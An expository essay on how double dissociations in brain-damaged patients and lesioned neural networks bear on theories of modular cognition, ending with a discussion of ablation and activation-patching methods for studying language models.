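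Two theories of reading explain the same failures differently. People with surface dyslexia can read "mint" but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with it, and many have also lost knowledge of what words mean. According to one theory, readers rely partly on meaning to pronounce irregular words, so a single loss explains both problems. According to a rival theory, the problems have separate causes and occur together because of how the brain is laid out. The first theory is more elegant, but some patients lose the meanings of words and still read irregular ones normally. Supporters of the first theory suggest that these patients relied less on meaning before they were injured. The psychologist Max Coltheart, who helped develop the rival theory, calls this circular, and there may be no record of how a patient read before the injury.

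### What a failure does to the odds

Bayes' theorem gives a formula for judging an explanation's likeliness, but there is no formula for judging its loveliness. The odds of one hypothesis against another after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the robot in the corridor goes to the right-hand bay, where the lamp is, although the parcel is in the dark bay on the left. It may be seeking the lamp, or it may be seeking the parcel but see badly in the dark. We start with even odds and suppose that the robot would go right with probability 0.8 if it seeks the lamp and 0.6 if it seeks the parcel but sees badly. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, so the odds move only from 1:1 to 4:3. Going right is weak evidence that the robot seeks the lamp,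 because a parcel-seeker with poor eyesight would probably have gone there too.

A control test can separate the hypotheses better. We light both bays brightly, so that the parcel is easy to see, and leave the lamp on the right. A lamp-seeker still goes right with probability 0.8, but a parcel-seeker now does so with probability 0.1. If the robot goes right again, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the odds become 32 to 3, or about 11 to 1, in favor of the lamp-seeker. Although the robot would be repeating the same mistake, the second one is much stronger evidence because a parcel-seeker would be unlikely to make it.

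Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, learning the first result doesn't change the probability of the second. This assumption could be wrong. If a loose wheel sometimes pulls the robot to the right, for example, a parcel-seeker that went wrong once is more likely to go wrong again. If that raises the probability of the second mistake from 0.1 to 0.4, the final odds are only 8 to 3.

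The calculation also leaves out every hypothesis that nobody thought of. One such hypothesis is that the robot goes right whenever anything is on the right, a rule that also fits its training. Suppose this rule gives each of the two mistakes a probability of 0.9, again independently, and that all three hypotheses start out equally probable:

| Hypothesis | First mistake | Mistake in control test | Final probability, two hypotheses | Final probability, three hypotheses |
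|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the lamp | 0.8 | 0.8 | 91% | 42% |
| Seeks the parcel, sees badly in the dark | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9% | 4% |
| Goes right if anything is there | 0.9 | 0.9 | not considered | 54% |

The lamp hypothesis still beats the eyesight hypothesis by 32 to 3, so the original comparison was correct, but the lamp hypothesis is no longer the most probable. Davies similarly warns that evidence favouring a theory of the mind over one competitor may not favour it over the others. In the robot's case, the remedy is to put the parcel on the right and the lamp on the left. If a lamp-seeker would go left with probability 0.8, and a robot of either other kind with probability 0.1, then seeing the robot go left raises the probability of the lamp hypothesis from 42% to 85%.

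The starting odds also matter. If what was known about how such robots learn had initially made the lamp hypothesis 100 times less probable than the eyesight hypothesis, it would still have been about nine times less probable after the first two results.

### Glymour's objection

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour asks whether evidence from patients could ever identify the mind's architecture. He treats each theory as a diagram of components and connections, and imagines a scientist who sees one patient after another and records which abilities each has kept. The scientist succeeds if she eventually settles on the right diagram and never abandons it, even if she doesn't know that it is right.

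Glymour begins with the generous assumptions that all healthy people have the same diagram, that damage only deletes parts of it, that an ability fails if any of its normal paths is missing, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up. The scientist can then answer many questions, but not all. For example, replacing a single component in a diagram with a chain of two may allow exactly the same patterns of deficits in patients.

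Identifying the architecture becomes much harder if damage can be partial. Suppose people can respond to a spoken or written word by saying it or writing it down, which makes four abilities, and according to one theory all four pass through a single central component. If damage is all-or-nothing, losing the central component destroys all four abilities, and losing an input or output channel destroys two. A patient who cannot write down spoken words but has the other three abilities would therefore refute the theory. But if the central component can be partly damaged, and writing down spoken words demands the most from it, the theory is consistent with this patient. Glymour concludes that identifying the architecture is "hopeless" unless researchers have strong prior knowledge of which abilities demand the most from each component.

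Davies replies that this sets the wrong standard. Other sciences don't need a method guaranteed to find the correct theory, and neuropsychology needs only evidence that can shift the balance between theories.

The reply is sound, but Glymour's example also shows how the shift can disappear. Suppose a rival theory adds a component used only for writing down spoken words, and we know that a patient has lost exactly one ability. The rival theory implies that it must be this one, while the single-component theory gives each of the four abilities an equal chance, so the loss of this ability favours the rival theory by 4 to 1. If someone then shows that writing down spoken words is the most demanding of the four, both theories predict the same loss and the ratio falls to 1 to 1. Glymour did not think neuropsychology was futile, and he wanted its practitioners to concentrate on measuring these demands.

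### Assumptions about minds and networks

Neuropsychologists need assumptions about how minds are organised and what damage does to them before they can say how probable a failure is under a theory. Three such assumptions are modularity, universality and subtractivity. Artificial networks satisfy them to different degrees.

Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (Caramazza and Coltheart, 2006) reports that researchers disagree about how strong this assumption should be. Coltheart accepts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's demanding account of modules, while Alfonso Caramazza assumes only that the mind has parts with different jobs. Even the weak version requires assuming that the modules are not all spread through the same brain tissue, because almost any injury would then harm all of them.

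Modules can also depend on one another too closely for damage to dissociate them. In *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, Bergeron gives the example of Broca's area, a brain region that may put speech sounds in order. It gets information about those sounds from another region, so damage to that other region would disrupt what Broca's area contributes to speech. Broca's area might still be able to put hand movements in order, and in that sense it would have a function of its own.

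Researchers need to test whether an artificial network is modular. Engineers build networks from layers and attention heads, but training does not necessarily give each one a distinct job.

Universality is the assumption that all uninjured people have the same mental architecture. Caramazza and Coltheart compare patients to snowflakes to explain why neuropsychologists need it. In a system with *n* components and *m* pathways, each of which an injury can impair or spare separately, there are 2<sup>*m*+*n*</sup> possible patterns of damage. With ten of each, that is more than a million. Two patients are then unlikely to have the same damage. Researchers can combine what they learn from them only by assuming that both had the same system before injury. The calculation exaggerates how unusual patients are, since real injuries do not produce every pattern equally often, and researchers have found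 nine patients much like KF. Universality is also in dispute. Viola (2020), in *Beyond the Platonic Brain*, argues that individual differences are a reason to replace the single standard model of the brain with several.

Artificial networks can be more alike than universality requires, or much less alike. An experimenter can damage thousands of identical copies of one trained network in different ways. Davies describes an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained one network to form plurals and past tenses and then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, while one copy did the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies would show this double dissociation is about 2 × 126 × 1 ÷ 13,720<sup>2</sup>, or 1.3 in a million.

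This tiny probability does not yet count against the theory that people use a single route for both kinds of verb, because we also need the corresponding probability for a network with two routes. Davies suggests finding it by damaging such a network in the same way. No hospital could supply enough patients to measure either probability.

However, networks from different training runs may differ in which part does what. A lesion study of a released model applies to every exact copy of it, but researchers would have to repeat the study on the next version.

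Subtractivity is the assumption that damage removes or impairs parts of the system but adds none, and leaves the other parts working as before. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, point out that brain-imaging studies of healthy people also assume modularity and universality, but only research on damage assumes subtractivity. The assumption still holds if patients find new ways of doing a task using components they already had. It also holds if a function moves to different tissue, because it concerns how the mind is organised, not where its functions are located in the brain.

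Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that nobody has shown that brain injuries create new mental components, and that the field's success is the best support for its assumptions. Other methods have also supported some of the field's theories. For example, Baddeley's experiments on students supported a conclusion first drawn from the patient KF. Without such evidence, the field's success would be weak support for its assumptions, because studies of patients all rely on them.

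An ablated network gains no new weights or connections unless someone retrains it, so it automatically satisfies one half of subtractivity. The other half, that the remaining parts still work as they did before, is less secure, and experimenters have to test it because those parts may receive values they never received before the ablation.

### The location of damage and the evidence from brain scans

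Teuber's discarded condition was that the two patients have injuries in different places. Davies uses an imaginary brain with two locations to show that meeting this condition can still strengthen the evidence. In one theory, a single route spread over both locations handles both regular and irregular verbs. In a rival theory, there are two routes, which are equally likely to be spread over both locations or to have one location each.

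Davies supposes that two patients form a double dissociation with probability 0.001 if everything is spread out. If each route has its own location, the probability is 0.1 for injuries in different places and zero for injuries in the same place. When the locations of the injuries are unknown, and they are equally likely to be in the same place or different places, a double dissociation favours two routes by 25.5 to 1. When the injuries are known to be in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5 to 1.

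This increase depends on the two patients having their routes in the same places. If one patient's routes are just as likely to be the other way round, the ratio falls back to 25.5. Exact copies of a network always have the same layout, so the location of damage is informative for them, though it may not be for networks from two training runs.

Psychologists have argued about whether brain scans can shift support in the same way. Coltheart thinks scans cannot decide between theories of the mind, because a theory with two modules does not predict where the brain will be active. Davies answers that such a theory does not by itself predict a double dissociation either. Both kinds of evidence need extra assumptions connecting the mind to the brain. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, also challenges the view that patients' behaviour is sufficient evidence.

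Still, Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, concludes that inferences from brain imaging are less secure than inferences from dissociations. One reason to think so is that a scan can show that a region is active during a task without showing that the task depends on it.

Studies of stroke recovery illustrate the difficulty. Fischer-Baum and Campana report that when patients with damage on one side of the brain do a language task, scans often show unusual activity on the other side. The healthy side may have taken over the lost function, the patient may be using a route that was always there, or the activity may be getting in the way. In one study, disrupting the active regions with magnetic pulses improved patients' speech, which suggests that the activity was interfering. But when a second stroke damaged the healthy side in other patients, they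 lost the abilities they had recovered, which suggests that it had been helping.

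## Can one mechanism produce a double dissociation?

A single mechanism can easily produce some double dissociations. Short proofs identify others that no single mechanism can produce if it meets certain conditions. Simulated networks show what can still produce those patterns.

### Two opposite failures from one resource

Shallice's simplest example of a resource artefact is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, perhaps only because rare words are harder. Teuber's remedy was to find a second patient with the opposite problem, but Shallice showed that this works only under some definitions of "opposite".

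Suppose one copy of a network has mild damage and another has severe damage, and they get these invented scores:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Severe damage | 10 | 30 |

The first copy is better at Task I and the second is better at Task II. If a double dissociation only requires each case to do significantly better on a different task, this is one. But a single resource can explain it, if Task I copes well with moderate losses and then collapses, while Task II declines steadily:

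| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% (mild damage) | 95 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 |
| 30% (severe damage) | 10 | 30 |

Phones behave rather like this as they lose signal. Downloads slow gradually, while a call stays clear for a long time and then breaks up. Someone who compared a phone with a fairly weak signal to one with a very weak signal might think that calls and downloads use different equipment.

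According to Davies, this kind of explanation assumes that damage reduces the amount of some resource and that performance does not improve on any task as the resource shrinks. Performance on each task can otherwise respond to the loss in any way, so one resource can explain many patterns.

### A stricter pattern

In the example, the mildly damaged copy did better than the other on both tasks, by 95 to 10 and by 70 to 30. Shallice's stricter pattern requires each case to do better than the other on one task. The two ablated networks in the earlier arithmetic and spelling example meet this requirement.

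No single resource of the kind Davies describes can produce the stricter pattern. If two cases differ only in how much of one resource they have left, the case with more must do at least as well on both tasks, because having more never worsens performance. So if each case does better than the other on one task, they must differ in some other way.

HM and KF meet the stricter requirement too, because HM was better than KF at repeating digits and KF was better at learning new material. A difference in how much of a single "memory capacity" each man had lost cannot explain both results.

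Psychologists often use a different test, in which each patient must score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that meeting this test doesn't guarantee the stricter pattern. Suppose 80 is the lowest normal score on both tasks. Patient A scores 98 on Task I and 79 on Task II, while patient B scores 20 and 81. Both patients fit the test, but the difference between 79 and 81 may be chance, and both may have a true score of 80 on Task II. A single resource would then be enough to explain the results, provided that Task II performance drops a little at first and then holds steady while Task I performance collapses. Researchers therefore have to compare the patients with each other, not just with healthy people.

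The stricter pattern still doesn't show that the tasks have separate machinery. Suppose two components, M1 and M2, both serve both tasks. Each percentage point of damage to M1 costs 2 points on Task I and half a point on Task II, and damage to M2 has the opposite effect:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 30% damage to M1 | 40 | 85 |
| 30% damage to M2 | 85 | 40 |

Each case scores 45 points higher than the other on one of the tasks, although neither task has its own component. Chater's blistered athletes are an everyday example. The pattern shows that the tasks depend on more than one resource, which is a much weaker conclusion than that each task has its own module.

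### Reversed association

The proof about the stricter pattern assumed that more of the resource never makes a score worse, but that assumption can fail. For example, two people answering quiz questions against the clock might differ only in caution, which raises accuracy and lowers speed. The cautious person answers 20 questions and gets 95% right, while the hasty person answers 40 and gets 70% right, so each beats the other on one measure. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) makes the general point that a crossover between two measures is compatible with one module if one measure rises with the module's output and the other falls.

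Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that works without knowing these directions. It looks for a reversed association, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. We can make one by adding a third case to the earlier scores:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | 10 | 30 |
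| Mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Third case | 60 | 85 |

Both scores rise from the severe case to the mild one. The Task I score then falls from the mild case to the third, while the Task II score keeps rising.

Dunn and Kirsner's result is that one process cannot produce this if each score depends on it monotonically, meaning that the score only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the process becomes more efficient. The proof is short:

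1. Call the efficiency of the process *p*. The two scores are *t*<sub>1</sub> = *g*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) and *t*<sub>2</sub> = *g*<sub>2</sub>(*p*), where *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are monotonic.
2. Because *g*<sub>1</sub> never turns back, each value of *t*<sub>1</sub> comes from just one value of *p*. We can therefore work backwards from the score to the process and write *p* = *g*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*t*<sub>1</sub>), which is also monotonic.
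3. Substituting this into the second score gives *t*<sub>2</sub> = *g*<sub>2</sub>(*g*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*t*<sub>1</sub>)). A monotonic function of a monotonic function is monotonic, so each score is a monotonic function of the other.
4. If *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> run in the same direction, the scores always move together. If they run in opposite directions, the scores always move apart. A reversed association needs both kinds of movement, so it is impossible.

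Flat stretches in the curves make no difference, because a score that stays level while the process changes cannot produce either of the movements required for a reversed association.

We can check this by plotting one score against the other. Under a single process, the points must lie on a line that only rises or only falls. In the example, as the Task I score rises from 10 to 60 to 95, the Task II score rises from 30 to 85 and then falls to 70.

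How strong a pattern we need depends on what we are willing to assume about the single process:

| Assumption about the two scores | Pattern that rules out a single process |
|---|---|
| None | No pattern does |
| Each is monotonic, in an unknown direction | A reversed association |
| Both rise as the process improves | A crossover is enough |

The last row is Shallice's case. It usually suits brain damage, because injuries rarely improve performance. There are exceptions, such as the stroke patients who spoke better when magnetic pulses disrupted part of the brain. The middle row is safer for measures such as speed or brain activity, where we may not know in advance whether the curve rises or falls.

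Real scores also contain random error, which can push a point off a smooth line. Henson notes that a reversed association needs only four significant differences, two for each pair of conditions. Testing a whole set of points for departures from a monotonic line is harder, and statisticians had not fully settled how to do it when he wrote. He also reports that few brain-imaging studies had found a clear reversed association.

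### What a reversed association leaves open

Dunn and Kirsner thought a reversed association could appear only if the underlying processes were functionally independent, meaning that the level of one does not determine the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in *Beyond Existence*. The version below changes a few details so that no quantity is negative.

Suppose both tasks use two processes, with efficiencies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 1. The score on Task I is *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the score on Task II is 2*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>. Improving one process without changing the other would raise both scores. But suppose the processes compete for effort, so that *p*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>.

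| *p*<sub>1</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both scores rise between the first two rows, but between the last two, Task I falls while Task II rises. This is a reversed association, even though you could calculate *p*<sub>2</sub> exactly from *p*<sub>1</sub>. A reversed association therefore doesn't show that an injury could damage one process without affecting the other.

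Kadlec and van Rooij also work out when a reversed association supports the stronger conclusion that the two processes are independent. This conclusion follows if each task uses only its own process and any link between the processes is monotonic. It also follows if both scores rise with both processes and the processes rise together whenever they are linked. They warn that the assumption of one process per task may often fail.

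Researchers disagree about whether two completely dependent processes should count as two. Dunn and Kirsner treated them as one, since a single number describes both. In the example, we could drop *p*<sub>2</sub> and write the Task I score as 1 + *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>, a single-process model whose score rises and then falls as *p*<sub>1</sub> increases. Kadlec and van Rooij think the distinction is still worth keeping. Either way, the data alone cannot exclude a single process with a hump-shaped score. To exclude it, a researcher needs a reason to think that more of the process would not eventually make the task harder.

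Hump-shaped responses are common in the brain. Henson discusses an example he credits to Page, a strip of cortex where each spot responds most to one pitch. Suppose an experimenter records from a spot tuned to 400 hertz and another tuned to 600 while playing tones of 200, 400 and 600 hertz. From 200 to 400 hertz, activity rises at both spots. From 400 to 600, it falls at the first spot and rises at the second. Henson says that whether this reveals two modules depends on the level of description, and the same could be said of Shallice's patients with blind spots.

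Henson raises a further problem for systems whose parts send signals to one another. If two measured regions get their input from earlier regions, a difference between those earlier regions may produce a reversed association, even if the measured regions do the same thing. The evidence then shows that there is more than one module among the measured regions and those before them. If signals also travel backwards, it shows only that there is more than one module in the network.

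### Plaut's network for concrete and abstract words

The proofs rule out certain single mechanisms, but they don't show how easily a realistic system with shared parts can imitate separate modules. Plaut studied this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a network that he and Shallice had built in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) to model GR's reading disorder. Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words, such as "table", better than abstract ones, such as "justice", but one patient, CAV, read abstract words better.

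The network learned to read 40 four-letter words aloud, by way of their meanings. The 20 concrete words and 20 abstract words came in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role". The network had several stages:

- 32 units represented the letters, and sent signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 units that represented features of meaning.
- 10 clean-up units exchanged signals with the meaning units, and pushed a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word.
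- Further units turned the meaning into a pronunciation.

Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, on the theory that concrete ideas are richer. Nothing else in the design distinguished the two types, and all 40 words used the same connections.

They then removed random connections at five sites, with 50 separate lesions for each site and level of severity. Two of the resulting averages appear below, with the scores of two real patients that Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, quotes for comparison:

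| | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units removed | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Network, 70% of connections from meaning to clean-up units removed | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |

Both pairs meet the stricter requirement. The network with damage near the letters read 24 percentage points more of the concrete words than the other network, and 17 points fewer of the abstract words. These figures are averages over 50 lesions, so a single unusual lesion cannot explain the differences. A second network with a different layout gave similar results.

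Plaut and Shallice attribute the pattern to concrete words having more features. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which drive the clean-up units strongly enough to repair errors caused by damage earlier in the network. An abstract word gets less help from the clean-up units and depends more on the direct path from the letters. Only severe damage to the clean-up path favoured abstract words. After losing 20% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units, the network read both kinds about equally well (78.9% of concrete words and 78.8% of abstract ones).

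Recordings from the undamaged network partly supported this account. Concrete words drove most clean-up units fully on or fully off, while abstract words left them near the middle of their range. But Plaut and Shallice had also predicted that abstract words would be closer to their final meanings before any clean-up, and they found that concrete words were closer.

*Commentary on Thomas* observes that standard neuropsychological reasoning would treat this result as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words. That conclusion would be wrong, because both paths serve both types of word to different degrees, as M1 and M2 do with their two tasks. Training produced this difference without any designer assigning the paths to different words.

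In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report a similar result from a smaller network without the intermediate and clean-up units. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten such networks on 80 words and made ten copies of each to simulate 100 patients. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

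This suggests that even one set of connections can produce opposite deficits, but the evidence is weaker than Plaut and Shallice's. Malharin and colleagues counted any patient whose errors were larger for one type of word, however small the difference. With 100 patients and random damage, we would expect some to show the less common deficit by chance. Malharin and colleagues also measured how far the network's output was from the correct pattern of features, instead of counting the words it got right, and concrete words have more features to get wrong.

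### Single dissociations in large networks

In 1995, the same year as Plaut's paper, Bullinaria and Chater seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that damaging a fully distributed network, in which every item uses many units and each unit contributes only a little, produced single dissociations but no double ones. Bullinaria later explained why in a chapter, using networks that learned both regular items, which follow the same rule as many others ("tint" rhymes with "mint"), and irregular items, which don't ("pint").

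Training a network on one regular item helps it learn others. When Bullinaria took a partly trained reading network and gave it extra practice on "dint", its pronunciation of "tint" improved, because both words need the same changes to the weights. Practice on "pint" made "tint" worse, and practice on "comb" had almost no effect. Over the course of training, the changes that regular words need add up, while those that irregular words need partly cancel out. The network therefore learns regular words sooner and produces them with a larger margin against error.

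Damage reverses the process. In one simulation, a network with 100 hidden units (units between the input and the output) learned 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. As Bullinaria removed connections, the total signals reaching the output units drifted towards zero, and the items with the smallest margins failed first. Irregular items therefore failed before regular ones that were equally common in training. Bullinaria and Chater saw much the same pattern when they removed hidden units, shrank all the weights or added random noise to them.

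Earlier researchers had found double dissociations in simulated networks, but their networks were very small. Suppose an output unit needs a positive total to give the right answer, and gets signals of +9, −4 and −3, which add up to +2. Losing the +9 makes the total −7, so the answer is wrong. If the same total came from a hundred small signals, losing one would barely change it. In a small network, losing a single hidden unit can therefore make the network get a particular word wrong, and by chance that word may be regular. Bullinaria says that each such unit acts as a module.

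He measured this by dividing each signal by the total it contributed to. Many signals were larger than the total with 30 hidden units, but very few were with 100. As Bullinaria and Chater made their networks larger, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones. Bullinaria thinks a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid this problem.

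A patient called KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words, while another, WB, read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. When Bullinaria damaged reading networks that had a single route, they reproduced KT's pattern but not WB's. This supports the traditional inference that reading uses more than one route, but he acknowledges that failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one.

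### The disagreement about modules

Bullinaria argues that his results and Plaut's are compatible. Plaut damaged his network in two places that contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, and damage to each produced the expected single dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater damaged networks in which no place had a special role. On this view, the only remaining question is whether Plaut's two places should be called "modules".

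Researchers use the word "module" in very different ways. Bullinaria notes that a module in Fodor's sense is innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere, while one in Coltheart's sense doesn't need any of these properties. Describing himself as a cynic, he suggests that everyone avoid the word and just describe their networks and how well they match the patients.

That would remove some of the confusion, but Plaut's result matters whatever we call the two places. According to *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, psychologists used to assign each component of the mind a specific function or type of representation. Someone who did this with Plaut's network might label one path "abstract words" and the other "concrete words", and would then wrongly predict that an abstract word never needs the clean-up units. The double dissociation correctly indicates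 that the two places do different things, but it doesn't show what each one does, and the tester's choice of tasks suggests the wrong answer.

### Frequent irregular words and rare regular ones

Bullinaria later found an exception to his own rule, starting from a simulation by Virginia Marchman in which a network learned the past tenses of verbs. Damage affected regular verbs more than irregular ones, the reverse of what Bullinaria and Chater had found. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, because irregular verbs are more common in English. Frequent practice also helps an item withstand damage, so Bullinaria argues that she mistook an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity.

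He then trained networks on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. At about 30 times as often, the advantages of regularity and frequency roughly balanced. Light damage now destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. This is again a resource artefact, in which the type that does worse depends on the severity of the damage.

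Bullinaria also obtained a true crossover by comparing two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. He needed both because of the earlier proof. If further cuts of one kind never improve performance on regular or irregular items, a more damaged network can't beat a less damaged one on either. But the two kinds of damage harmed regular and irregular items at different rates, so the networks differed in more than how much of a single resource they had lost.

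This is a more serious counterexample than Plaut's, because no part of the network matters more for one type of item than the other. A tester who saw only the scores might wrongly infer separate modules for regular and irregular items. But the crossover depended on a particular balance of frequencies and on particular amounts of each kind of damage. We should therefore expect crossovers to be rare in networks like this, so the evidence from one can still favour theories under which they would be common.

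The balance may be less of a coincidence in language. Bullinaria cites work by Hare and Elman showing that irregular words tend to disappear or become regular over the centuries unless people use them often. The irregular words that survive are therefore mostly frequent, so regularity and frequency offset each other in real vocabularies as they did in his network. He thinks researchers will have to check case by case whether this explains any real patients.

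### What a study needs to report

At a minimum, a study needs to report both cases' scores on both tasks and test whether each case really does better than the other on one of them. Reporting only labels such as "impaired" and "spared" can hide a resource artefact. If one measure might get worse as the underlying process improves, the study also needs a third condition that could reveal a reversed association.

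Scores at several levels of damage are much more useful than scores at one. They show whether the task with the worse score changes as damage increases, as it did in Bullinaria's network, and whether either score improves. An improvement would undermine the proof that a crossover rules out a single resource. Researchers should report each site and kind of damage separately, since a crossover between losing units and losing connections may mean something quite different from a crossover between damage at two sites.

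Researchers also need to report the lesions that showed nothing interesting. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were just the two ends of a bell curve. Readers who see only these extremes cannot tell them from evidence of two mechanisms, and the same problem arises with rare cases picked from a large group of patients. Reporting every lesion lets readers check whether the extremes are further out than expected by chance.

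The number of hidden units also matters in simulated networks, and the best check is to repeat the lesions in a larger network. The two sets of test items should match in frequency, regularity and anything else that affects how well a network learns them. When matching is impossible, as it often is with real words, the researcher can vary one factor at a time and see whether the dissociation changes with it.

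Finally, researchers should report what happened between the damage and the test. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and found only a small difference in how frequency affected regular and irregular words. After they retrained it, the difference grew into a strong dissociation like the one in surface dyslexia. Patients usually have weeks or years to relearn before a psychologist tests them, so some of the sharpest clinical dissociations may result as much from recovery as from the injury. Researchers who lesion language models can avoid this problem by testing before any retraining.

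## Does a damaged network still run the original computation?

Testing a network before any retraining rules out relearning, but subtractivity also requires the surviving parts to work as they did before the damage. Whether they do depends partly on what researchers put in place of the removed part.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Each attention head in a language model produces a list of numbers, which the model adds to a running total that later components take as input. Experimenters usually ablate a head by overwriting its output while the model runs, leaving its weights unchanged. They can replace the output with zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), or its output on some other input (resample ablation).

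To see why the choice matters, suppose that a head outputs a single number, which the model adds directly to its score for the answer "true". The head outputs 6 on a certain true statement and 2 on a matching false one, and its average over a large body of text is 5. We ablate it while the model reads the true statement:

| Replacement | Head's output | Fall in the score for "true" |
|---|---|---|
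| None | 6 | 0 |
| Average output | 5 | 1 |
| Output on the false statement | 2 | 4 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 |

The head's measured importance is 1, 4 or 6, depending on what replaces its output. The fall of 4 measures how much the head helps to distinguish the true statement from the false one. The fall of 6 also includes 2 points that the head adds whether the statement is true or false. The fall of 1 is small because the head's average output happens to be close to its output on this statement.

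*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. A dose of 1 is the head's normal output, −1 is its output on the matching statement, and 0 is halfway between them. In our example, the average has a dose of 0.5 and zero has a dose of −2. Zero ablation therefore does more than remove the head's signal, because it moves the output 1.5 times as far as replacing the true statement with the false one would.

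### Activation patching

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces an internal value from one run of a model with the value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the output of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's output with the saved value.
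3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Experimenters also patch values from a successful run into a failing one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a common way to score the result, as the share of lost performance that the patch recovers. If the model scores 5 on the original prompt, 1 on an altered prompt and 4 on the altered prompt with the patch, the recovery is (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 75%.

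Recovery tests whether restoring a component is enough to bring back the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the component. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one fully recovers the behaviour, but ablating only one leaves it intact.

### Internal states that never occur naturally

A patch can put a network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

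An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. It is more worrying if it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its total input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. To turn a class B state into a class A state, they added the difference between the average states of the two classes, which is a common kind of patch:

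| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the patch, the network assigns both class B inputs to class A. The patch changes the first input's classification only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the final outputs might wrongly conclude that the patch had used the network's normal way of recognising class A.

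Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states and checking whether the effect survives. In this example it disappears. But because even the average of the two natural class A states has a total of zero, the check also cancels the change to the second input, which relied on a unit that class A normally uses. An average of natural states can be unnatural, so mean ablation does not guarantee a realistic replacement.

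The problem is common in practice. Grant and colleagues tested three popular intervention methods on language models, and all three produced states that differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other. They point out that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. On artificial data, they trained a patching method to stay close to natural states, which reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. The patches still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. Patches closer to natural states also tended to work better on classes the method had not been trained on.

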